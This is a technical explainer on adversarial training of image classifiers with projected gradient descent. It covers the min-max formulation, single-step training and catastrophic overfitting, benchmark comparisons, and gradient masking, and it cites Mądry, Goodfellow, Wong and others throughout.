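# Adversarial training with projected gradient descent: the min-max problem, what the search finds, and how it compares with sampling

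## The problem and its formulation as a minimum over a maximum

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model to stay accurate when someone slightly alters its inputs to cause an error. Each step changes the training examples to raise the model's error, then adjusts the model to do better on the changed examples. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues at MIT (2017), introduced the standard form of the method. It wrote the task as a single mathematical problem, a minimum over a maximum, and solved it approximately with a gradient-based search. The method was developed in image classification, which also provides the simplest examples.

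### Classifiers and ordinary training

A classifier is a function that assigns an input one label from a fixed list. For an image, the input x is a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, so each x contains 3,072 numbers. A neural network computes a probability for every label from x through a chain of simple arithmetic operations, and predicts the label with the highest probability. The adjustable constants in these operations, often many millions of them, are the network's parameters, written together as θ.

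Training means choosing θ, which requires a measure of how badly the classifier does on an example. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, L(θ, x, y) = −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y. At p = 0.99 the loss is 0.01, at p = 0.5 it is 0.69, and at p = 0.01 it is 4.6. Cross-entropy changes gradually with θ and has a useful gradient, which is the list of numbers that gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises when that parameter alone increases a little. The number of mistakes is a more direct measure, but it stays constant as θ changes and then jumps, so it can't be used to tell which way to move θ.

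Ordinary training aims to minimize E[L(θ, x, y)], the expected loss over the distribution of inputs and labels. In practice, it uses the average loss over the training set as an estimate of this expectation. Each step computes the gradient of the average loss on a small batch of examples and moves θ a short way in the opposite direction. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

One can also hold θ fixed and take the gradient with respect to the input. This gradient shows whether a small increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the loss, and an attacker can use that information directly.

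### An adversarial example

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered that changes hardly visible to the eye can make a network misclassify an image. They altered photographs that a well-known network had classified correctly until it labelled every one of them an ostrich. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, caused a similar error with a single calculation. They moved every pixel value of an image by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces their altered picture of a panda, which the network labels a gibbon although it still looks like a panda.

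Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such a small change can matter. The model computes a score by multiplying each input number by a weight and adding the results. If an attacker moves each of n numbers by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size m, the score shifts by εmn. This shift grows with n, which is large for images, even though each number moves by only ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

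### What the adversary may change

Defending against such changes requires specifying which ones are allowed. The perturbation δ is the change added to the input x, and the perturbation set S contains every δ that the adversary may use. An adversarial example is an input x + δ, with δ in S, that the model gets wrong.

Most work defines S through a norm, a measure of the size of a list of numbers. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest entry in absolute value, so the condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε lets the adversary change every pixel value at once, each by at most ε. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A limit on it lets the adversary make small changes to many pixel values or a larger change to one.

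Papers often use ε = 8/255. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1. A limit of 8/255 allows each value to move by 8 levels, about 3 per cent of the range, so a value of 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. For the ℓ2 norm, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) uses a limit of 128/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, that limit allows a change of 128 levels in a single value, or of about 2.3 levels in each of the 3,072 values. Every value in the changed image must also stay between 0 and 1.

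The set has to be small enough that the correct label stays correct. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white, Mądry and colleagues allow ε = 0.3, and a person can still read the digits. Above 0.5 the problem becomes meaningless, because the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A norm is also a crude measure of what people notice. If a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, a viewer sees no important change, but the shifted image is often far outside the ℓ∞ set. Mądry and colleagues say that better notions of perceptual similarity remain to be found.

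### The objective

With these pieces in place, the problem that Mądry and colleagues set is

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. With the model fixed, the attacker solves the inner maximization by finding, for each input x with label y, the allowed perturbation δ that gives the highest loss. The trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing the parameters θ that make the average of these losses as small as possible. Deleting "max over δ in S" and the remaining δ gives the formula for ordinary training.

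In one simple case the inner maximum has a formula. Logistic regression separates two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, with a single weighted sum w·x + b, and its loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). An adversary with an ℓ∞ limit of ε can push the sum in the wrong direction by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The worst-case loss is therefore

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

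Robust training of this model is equivalent to ordinary training with every example's margin reduced by ε‖w‖₁. This reduction can be large enough to change most predictions. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of unchanged digits and 99% of digits perturbed with ε = 0.25.

Deep networks have no such formula. Gowal and colleagues note that finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. The ℓ∞ set around a CIFAR-10 image has 2^3072 corners. Mądry and colleagues therefore search with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps on the input and returns to S whenever a step leaves it. They then update θ with the gradient of the loss at the perturbation found, which they justify with Danskin's theorem.

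### What a small value guarantees

The objective is attractive because it covers all attacks within S, including those that nobody has invented yet. If the maximum loss at x is small enough, no allowed perturbation δ succeeds. Any maximum below log 2, about 0.69, is small enough, because a classifier that picks the wrong label gives the correct one a probability of at most one half. So if the average worst-case loss is v, the adversary can break at most a share v/0.69 of inputs. An average of 0.07 would cap that share at about one in ten.

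All of this holds for the true maximum. A search that stops early returns a loss below the maximum, so a small loss shows only that this search failed to find a larger one. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, warn that gradient-based searches often stop early, which makes models look safer than they are.

The same caution applies to the two figures by which researchers judge a model. Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The attack belongs to the definition, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, and robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case figure. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues shows how much this matters. At ε = 8/255 its accuracy depended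 on the attack as follows:

| Attack on the same model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| One gradient step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The true worst-case accuracy of that model is at most 45.8%, and the results in the table do not rule out a much lower value. A lower bound on the accuracy requires a different method, one that bounds the loss from above over all of S.

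### Where the formulation comes from

Preparing for the worst case is much older than neural networks. Mądry and colleagues trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald, who developed it in papers from 1939 onwards. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, distinguished decision rules that minimize an average risk from rules that minimize the maximum risk, and treated the statistician's problem as a game between two players in which one's gain is the other's loss. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, illustrates the worst-case rule with a table of payoffs for three alternatives under five possible scenarios. The right-hand column below adds the plain average:

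| Alternative | Payoffs in the five scenarios | Worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 4, 4, 6, 9 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 8, 9, 7, 1, 2 | 1 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 8, 8, 3, 7, 5 | 3 | 6.2 |

Wald's rule picks alternative 1, whose worst payoff is the highest. Someone who thought the five scenarios equally likely would pick alternative 3. Wald's rule uses no probabilities. Sniedovich stresses that it assumes only that the true scenario is in the set. With losses in place of payoffs, the same rule becomes a minimum over a maximum.

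Robust optimization, a branch of applied mathematics, applies this rule to problems with imprecise data. One specifies an uncertainty set of values that the data might take and looks for the solution whose worst case over the set is best. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, applied the idea to neural networks by placing an uncertainty set around each training example. They judged the exact inner maximum intractable, so they replaced the loss with its linear approximation. For each step on the parameters to decrease the loss, they took one step on the input to increase it, which they expected to double the computation needed for training. In the same month, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, published essentially the same objective and also linearized the inner problem.

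The formula existed before 2017. Mądry and colleagues added a search of many steps, experimental evidence that the search works better than earlier researchers had feared, and harder tests. They had reason to want harder tests because Shaham and colleagues had tested only against a one-step attack and had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, well past the point where every image can be turned into the same grey.

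Mądry and colleagues loosely call their objective a "saddle point" problem. In game theory, a saddle point is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by moving alone, and the order of play doesn't matter there. Order does matter in adversarial training, because the adversary picks δ for each input after seeing θ, which can raise the loss but never lower it compared with a game in which the adversary commits first. The classical theorems showing that the two orders give the same value assume a loss that is convex in one player's choice and concave in the other's, and the loss of a deep network is neither. The objective doesn't presuppose an equilibrium, and the guarantee doesn't need one because it depends only on the inner maximum at the θ where training ends.

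### Search or sample

A probability distribution over S assigns each perturbation a weight, and the weights add up to one. Drawing a sample from it means picking a perturbation at random, with each one's chance of being picked equal to its weight.

Training on sampled perturbations would replace the inner maximum with an average and avoid a search that nobody can complete, but the early evidence was discouraging. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits until they were hardly readable, and about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes roughly one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained networks on digits with random noise of size up to ε. These networks misclassified 86% to 90% of one-step adversarial examples, about as many as a network trained without noise (89.4%). Adversarial training cut the error rate to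 17.9%.

The linear model shows why random sampling fails to find the worst case. If each of the n input values moves up or down by ε at random, most of the effects on the score cancel. With weights of equal size m, the typical shift is εm√n, while the worst-case shift is εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3072, so the worst-case shift is √3072, or about 55, times the typical one, and no feasible number of random draws will come near it.

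But Szegedy and Goodfellow and their colleagues drew their noise without regard to the loss. A distribution can also favour the perturbations that raise the loss most, and the more strongly it favours them, the closer its average loss comes to the maximum. Whether training can sample perturbations instead of finding the worst one depends on the distribution and on how much computation it takes to sample from it.

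## How projected gradient ascent builds an adversarial example

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is called descent because it minimizes the negative of the loss, which means each step moves uphill on the loss itself. Only the starting point is random. Adding noise at every step would turn the search into Langevin dynamics, a sampling method.

### The steps of the search

The search needs an input x with its label y, a step size α and a number of steps K. For the ℓ∞ set with limit ε it runs as follows:

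1. Draw each entry of δ at random, uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute g, the gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the input.
3. Replace δ by δ + α·sign(g). Every pixel value moves up or down by α.
4. Project δ back onto the perturbation set: set every entry above ε to ε, and every entry below −ε to −ε.
5. Clip x + δ so that every pixel value lies between 0 and 1.
6. Repeat items 2 to 5 until K steps are complete, then return x + δ.

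Item 2 uses backpropagation, which also supplies the gradient for θ. A forward pass computes the loss, and a backward pass applies the chain rule from the loss back to the pixels. In item 4, each entry has its own limits, so correcting the entries one by one gives the nearest allowed point.

Take an image of two pixels with values 0.50 and 0.40, and let ε = 0.10 and α = 0.04. Suppose the random start is δ = (0.03, −0.05) and the gradient there has signs (+, −). The first step adds (0.04, −0.04) and gives (0.07, −0.09), which is within the limit. If the signs stay the same, the second step gives (0.11, −0.13). Both entries now exceed ε in magnitude, so the projection moves δ to the corner (0.10, −0.10), which makes the image (0.60, 0.30). Further steps with the same signs end at the same corner. If the first sign later turns negative, the next step goes to (0.06, −0.10), so the search can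 leave a corner.

Clipping has no effect in this example. If the second pixel had started at 0.06, a change of −0.10 would have made its value negative, and clipping it to 0 would have reduced the change to −0.06.

### Why the step uses the sign

For a small step d, the loss changes by about g·d, the sum of the products gᵢdᵢ. The steepest step under the ℓ∞ norm maximizes this sum while keeping every entry of d between −α and α. Each product depends on only one entry of d, so one can maximize each separately by choosing dᵢ = α·sign(gᵢ). Each entry then contributes α|gᵢ| to the sum, and the whole step increases the loss by about α‖g‖₁.

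With gradient g = (0.8, −0.1) and step size α = 0.04, the sign step (0.04, −0.04) increases the loss by 0.036 to first order. A step along the gradient, scaled to the same limit, is (0.04, −0.005) and increases it by 0.0325. The second pixel has little influence on the loss, but the ℓ∞ norm lets the adversary change it by the full 0.04 without changing the first pixel any less.

Under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the combined size of the entries of δ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives g·d ≤ ‖g‖₂‖d‖₂, with equality when d points along g, so the steepest step of length α is αg/‖g‖₂. In the example, this step is about (0.0397, −0.0050). The projection changes too. If δ is longer than ε, the algorithm multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂, which shortens it to length ε and keeps its direction.

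Both versions discard the size of the gradient. Mądry and colleagues say they use sign steps because this makes the step size easier to choose. In a two-class model, the input gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label. Other things equal, the gradient is fifty times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5, so a search with raw gradient steps would barely move on the examples that the model classifies most confidently.

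### Settings and the random start

These are the training settings of Mądry and colleagues and Gowal and colleagues:

| Source and data | Norm | Limit ε | Steps | Step size α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 40 | 0.01 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 7 | 2/255 |
| Gowal and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 10 | 2/255 |
| Gowal and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 128/255 | 10 | 15/255 |

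In every row, the steps together cover more than ε, so a search that started at x could reach the edge of the set. On CIFAR-10, seven steps of 2 levels cover 14 levels of the set's full width of 16, so a pixel that starts at −8 can reach +6 but not +8. Gowal and colleagues report that training with fewer than seven steps often produces models whose gradients mislead the attack, unless one takes special care, and that using more than ten steps brought no significant improvement.

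Without a random start, the search would always begin at δ = 0, depend on the gradient at x, and follow the same path whenever θ was the same. Different starts lead to different local maxima, so an attacker can run PGD several times and keep the perturbation with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues found that such restarts lowered their MNIST model's accuracy under 100-step PGD from 91.8% with one start to 89.3% with twenty. They use no restarts during training, because each example gets a new start on each of the many passes over the data.

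### What the search costs

Ordinary training computes one gradient per batch, with respect to the parameters. Adversarial training with K search steps first computes K gradients with respect to the input, so each update takes K + 1 gradients. That makes 8 for the CIFAR-10 settings of Mądry and colleagues, 41 for their MNIST settings, and 2 for a single-step search.

Measured times agree with this count. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports that one pass over CIFAR-10 (an epoch) took 105 seconds with seven-step PGD and 25 seconds with a single step. The ratio is about 4, and the count predicts 8/2 = 4.

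The number of epochs matters as much. On Wong and colleagues' hardware, the original CIFAR-10 code needed 205 epochs and about 83 hours. They then used seven-step PGD to train a different network to 50.7% robust accuracy in 69 minutes, with half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and falls once. Most of the reduction in time came from general training methods rather than changes to the attack.

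Other methods shorten training by changing the search. "Free" adversarial training (Shafahi and colleagues, 2019) computes the gradients for the input and for θ in the same backward pass and repeats each batch several times. Its advantage disappeared when Wong and colleagues applied the same general speed-ups to both methods, after which each took about 17.5 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy.

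In *Amata*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2020) begin training with a few large search steps and gradually move to many small ones. They argue that a network still learning basic features doesn't need accurate adversarial examples, and they report similar or better robustness in a third to a half of the time. Their convergence proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the input, which would give each perturbation set a single maximum. The proof therefore doesn't cover losses with several local maxima, which make the search difficult.

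### Training with a single step

The search that takes the least compute is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Goodfellow and colleagues used this one-step attack to alter the panda. It starts at δ = 0 and moves straight to ε·sign(g). By the derivation above, this is the exact maximum if the loss is linear across the whole perturbation set. Training on FGSM examples therefore works only as long as the loss stays close to linear there.

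Mądry and colleagues found that training on single-step FGSM examples failed at large ε. Their networks overfitted to these examples, did poorly on unchanged images and had no robustness against PGD. They identify this as label leaking, a failure known from earlier work. FGSM computes the perturbation from the correct label and moves every pixel up or down by exactly ε, so the perturbation can form a pattern from which the network learns to infer the label. At small ε, the loss was often linear enough for FGSM and PGD to find similar examples, so training on FGSM examples was reasonable.

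Wong and colleagues revived the method with two changes. They started from a random perturbation, as PGD does, and took a step of 1.25ε before projecting. They trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, and tested with 50-step PGD and ten restarts:

| Training search | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step of ε from zero | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| One step of ε from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% |
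| One step of 1.25ε from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step of 2ε from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% |

They also checked small MNIST networks with an exact solver, which computes the true worst case instead of searching for it. At ε = 0.1, the solver verified 96.8% of test digits for single-step training and 96.7% for PGD training. The robustness from single-step training was therefore real in that case, though the networks were tiny and ε was a third of the value used in training.

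### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Training goes well for many epochs, and then robust accuracy against PGD suddenly falls to zero. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes robust overfitting, a different problem, as a gradual decline in robust accuracy on test data. Wong and colleagues suggest that catastrophic overfitting may explain why earlier attempts at single-step training failed. It only partly matches label leaking, because the networks of Mądry and colleagues did badly on unchanged images, while the collapsed networks here classify 85% of them correctly.

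Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded what happens at the collapse. They trained a network with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255, and around epoch 23 three quantities changed together:

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

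Gradient alignment is the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at x and the gradient at a random point of the perturbation set. It equals 1 if the loss is linear over that set, and a value near 0 means the two gradients are almost perpendicular. After the collapse, the gradient at x gave almost no information about the gradient elsewhere in the set.

A one-dimensional example shows how this can make the search fail. Suppose the loss rises from δ = 0 to a peak at 0.4ε and then falls to a low value at ε. FGSM follows the initial slope past the peak to ε and returns an example with low loss. PGD with steps of ε/4 goes to 0.25ε and then to 0.5ε, where the slope has reversed, so it stays close to the peak. The parameter update lowers the loss only at the point that the search returns. With FGSM, bending the loss surface so that the loss is low at ε reduces the training loss as much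 as lowering the loss everywhere, but it leaves the peak in place.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the failure even in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, which strongly amplifies small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the failure to particular filters in deep networks.

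### Why a random start helps

Training on corners of the perturbation set does no harm if the search finds good ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion moved every perturbation found by ten-step PGD to a corner before training on it, and robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD. They were testing Wong and colleagues' idea that a random start works because it produces perturbations throughout the set, while plain FGSM produces only corners.

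Their own explanation is that the random start shortens the perturbation, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. With a step of 1.25ε, some entries end inside the limit, so the typical change per pixel is about 7 levels instead of 8. If this explanation is right, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should do as well as FGSM with the random start. It reached 45.4%, compared with 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% for plain FGSM with the full step, all with early stopping.

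*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes instead that the random start lets training recover after a collapse has begun. In its experiments, plain FGSM training also stayed robust through several collapses and recoveries when a few batches of PGD were used at each collapse. In both accounts, randomness is one of several ways to keep the search accurate.

On either account, a random start gives limited protection against collapse. In the experiments of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, it raised the largest ε at which single-step training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. Two-step PGD also collapsed, at larger values of ε. The protection can also fail as training continues. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. On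 ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, however, training with a random start at 6/255 collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM did not, though Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat that run with other random seeds.

### Remedies and the state of cheap training

The simplest remedy is to measure PGD accuracy during training and stop when it drops. Early stopping preserves some robustness but leaves clean accuracy at 71% (see the first table of results), because the network has not finished learning.

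Other remedies are meant to keep the single step accurate. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds a penalty for low gradient alignment. It prevented collapse even at ε = 32/255 and over 200 epochs, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes N-FGSM as using stronger random noise and omitting the projection. FGSM-PGI starts each search from perturbations found earlier in training. *SORA* (2026) describes other methods that adapt the step size during training, including one that adapts it separately for each example.

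*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that a few "abnormal" examples appear before the collapse. The search lowers their loss instead of raising it, as in the one-dimensional example, and penalizing them prevents the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in the training data so that the network gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. In this comparison, the FGSM perturbation acts as the pattern, which is close to the older idea of label leaking.

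Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty methods with the same networks, training schedule and data. They tested with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of strong attacks that needs no tuning. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 1,996 s |
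| FGSM with random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 1,902 s |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 1,941 s |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 5,612 s |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.7% | 49.9% | 2,647 s |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 2,605 s |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 2,937 s |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 6,954 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 s |

LIET removes label information during training, and NuAT penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the parameters over many updates. The benchmark uses weight averaging with the single-step methods, so the last row is the fair comparison. The best single-step methods come within about half a percentage point of that row's result and take roughly 40% as long. They surpass PGD training on CIFAR-10 only when PGD is used without averaging.

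Most collapses also don't show in the table, because Pan and Yao keep the parameters from whichever epoch had the best PGD accuracy on held-out images. Plain FGSM therefore scores 37.3%, although such runs normally end near zero. Some failures are still visible in the results for ELLE, which encourages the loss to be locally linear. It averaged 47.2% under 50-step PGD but 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points between runs. Results can also change with the data. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, NuAT fell to 14.4%, while LIET reached 26.6% and PGD with weight averaging reached 26.9%.

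In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the parameters of a plain FGSM run every few dozen batches and found that the collapse took about 75 batches. In one interval of 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. With the running average of the parameters, PGD accuracy stayed at 44–46%. Along a straight line from the averaged parameters to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but about three quarters of the robustness disappeared. The collapse therefore can't be detected from the training loss, and minimizing that loss doesn't push the parameters back.

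Pan proposes resetting the parameters to their running average when PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Combined with penalties similar to NuAT's, the reset reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 in about half the time of PGD training, and 27.15% on CIFAR-100. The reset doesn't work for plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts too.

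The evidence for the reset is still limited. None of the four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, but Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%, and only one of them triggered the reset. The result in that run was sensitive to the reset's timing. A threshold of 8 points led to 50.6% robust accuracy, while a threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later and led to 7.9%. Another run, during development, lost its robustness on the test images while its PGD accuracy on the held-out images stayed high, so no threshold would have detected this.

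## What projected gradient ascent finds

PGD stops at a perturbation with a certain loss, and for a deep network nobody can usually say how much higher the true maximum lies. The loss that PGD reaches is a lower bound on the maximum, because an allowed perturbation actually produces it. An upper bound has to come from a verifier, a program that calculates a value which the loss can't exceed anywhere in the perturbation set. For every input,

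loss reached by PGD ≤ true maximum ≤ verifier's bound.

If a verifier's upper bound on the loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), no allowed perturbation makes the model misclassify the input. A misclassified PGD example proves that such a perturbation exists. When PGD finds no error and the verifier's bound is above log 2, neither result shows whether one exists.

Verifiers often can't settle whether an attack has missed an adversarial example, because they are imprecise. Simple verifiers compute a range of possible values for each unit, layer by layer, and these ranges grow too wide. Suppose two units both output the same pixel value, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but a verifier that treats the two ranges separately gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness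 with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, judged that defences with proofs were not yet competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large perturbations. Most robust accuracies for adversarially trained models therefore come from attacks alone, and a weak attack can make them too high.

### Many maxima of similar height

Mądry and colleagues tested whether the inner maximization is tractable by starting PGD from many random points in the ℓ∞ set around the same image, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Earlier researchers had expected it to be intractable because the loss of a deep network can have many local maxima.

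"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" plots the loss over 20 PGD runs per image on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The loss rose in a fairly consistent way and flattened after a few steps, and the runs ended at similar values, especially on CIFAR-10. In a second experiment, PGD started from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset, and every run continued until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image fell in a narrow band with no outliers on both standard and adversarially trained networks, though they were much lower on the adversarially trained ones.

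The runs reached different maxima. The distances between their end points were close to the expected distance between two random points in the set. The angles between them were close to 90°, as expected for unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions, where the cosine of the angle is typically about 1/√3072, or 0.018. Along a straight line from one maximum to another, the loss fell in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some of the perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so a single step along that gradient would have moved away from them.

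### The first-order adversary

From these results Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, will find significantly better maxima than PGD. They called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. If the conjecture holds, a network that resists PGD resists every first-order attack. They compared the restriction to first-order attacks with cryptography, where a standard definition of security considers only attackers limited to polynomial computation time. Most optimization in machine learning uses first-order methods, so first-order attacks would still include most practical ones.

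They also acknowledged that isolated maxima with a much higher loss may exist. If one random start in 10,000 led to such a maximum, 100,000 starts would almost certainly find it. But a region can be wide and still fill almost none of a high-dimensional set. A box that covers 99% of the range of each of 3,072 pixel values contains only 0.99^3072, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, of the volume. If only searches that started inside that box reached a higher maximum, 100,000 random starts would almost surely miss it.

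Adding more starts would also fail to reveal a weakness in the search procedure itself, because all the runs used the same procedure and the weakness would lower all their final losses together. The agreement among those losses shows that PGD gives consistent results, but not that it comes close to the maximum.

### The attack tables

Tests of the trained networks against different attacks gave the conjecture partial support. These are results for the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues at ε = 0.3:

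| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| One gradient step | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |
| Targeted attack, 40 steps, one start | 92.7% |
| 40 steps on a margin loss | 94.0% |
| PGD on a separately trained copy, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 95.7% |

The margin loss, due to Carlini and Wagner, is the highest logit of any wrong label minus the logit of the correct one. Logits are the scores that the network converts into probabilities. In the last row, the attacker computes the perturbations on a copy of the network and applies them to the original.

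With 40 steps and one start, the targeted attack, which aims for a particular wrong label, did slightly better than PGD, and the margin attack did slightly worse. On CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD was the strongest attack tested. It left 45.8% of images correctly classified, compared with 46.8% for the 30-step margin attack and 64.2% for seven-step PGD examples made on a separately trained copy of the model. The margin attack used the same search with a different loss, and the examples made on the copy came from an attacker with less information, so these comparisons covered only a small part of the range of first-order attacks.

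PGD also became a stronger attack with more computation. On MNIST, the error rate rose from 6.8% with 40 steps and one start to 10.7% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, going from 7 steps to 20 lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. Losses that look concentrated in a histogram can still fall on both sides of the decision boundary, so a slightly higher maximum can turn a correct answer into an error.

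The structure of the MNIST network may explain part of the gain from restarts. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of these passed on a scaled pixel value only above a threshold. If a pixel lies below all three thresholds, its gradient is zero and a sign step leaves it unchanged, even if a change of 0.3 would raise it above one. A random start can place the pixel above a threshold, where the gradient is useful.

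### Gradient masking

In some networks the gradient is misleading almost everywhere. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples, and it had no robustness against PGD. It correctly classified 90.3% of unchanged images and 95.1% of new FGSM examples computed from its own gradients, but only 53.7% of FGSM examples computed from the gradients of a different network with ordinary training. Researchers use the term gradient masking for cases like this, where adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't lead to them.

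PGD can fail for the same reason. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed, without proof, to be robust against attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partially, within the limits that each defence had set for the attacker.

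They found three ways in which a defence can spoil the gradient, and each needed its own remedy:

- **Shattered gradients** come from operations without a useful derivative, such as rounding. The attacker computes the loss with the real operation but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from randomness at test time. The attacker averages the gradient over several random draws. For a defence that randomly switched off units in the network, ten draws per step were enough, and accuracy fell to zero at ε = 0.031.
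- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations, for example a defence that runs an optimization loop on every input before classifying it. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid differentiating through the loop.

Thermometer encoding was one of the defences that shattered gradients. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A very small change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy at ε = 0.031 against a search they had adapted to the encoding. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with gradual ramps when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%, because the network had learned to resist only the weaker search used in its training. The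 model of Mądry and colleagues, which used no encoding, kept 47% in the same study.

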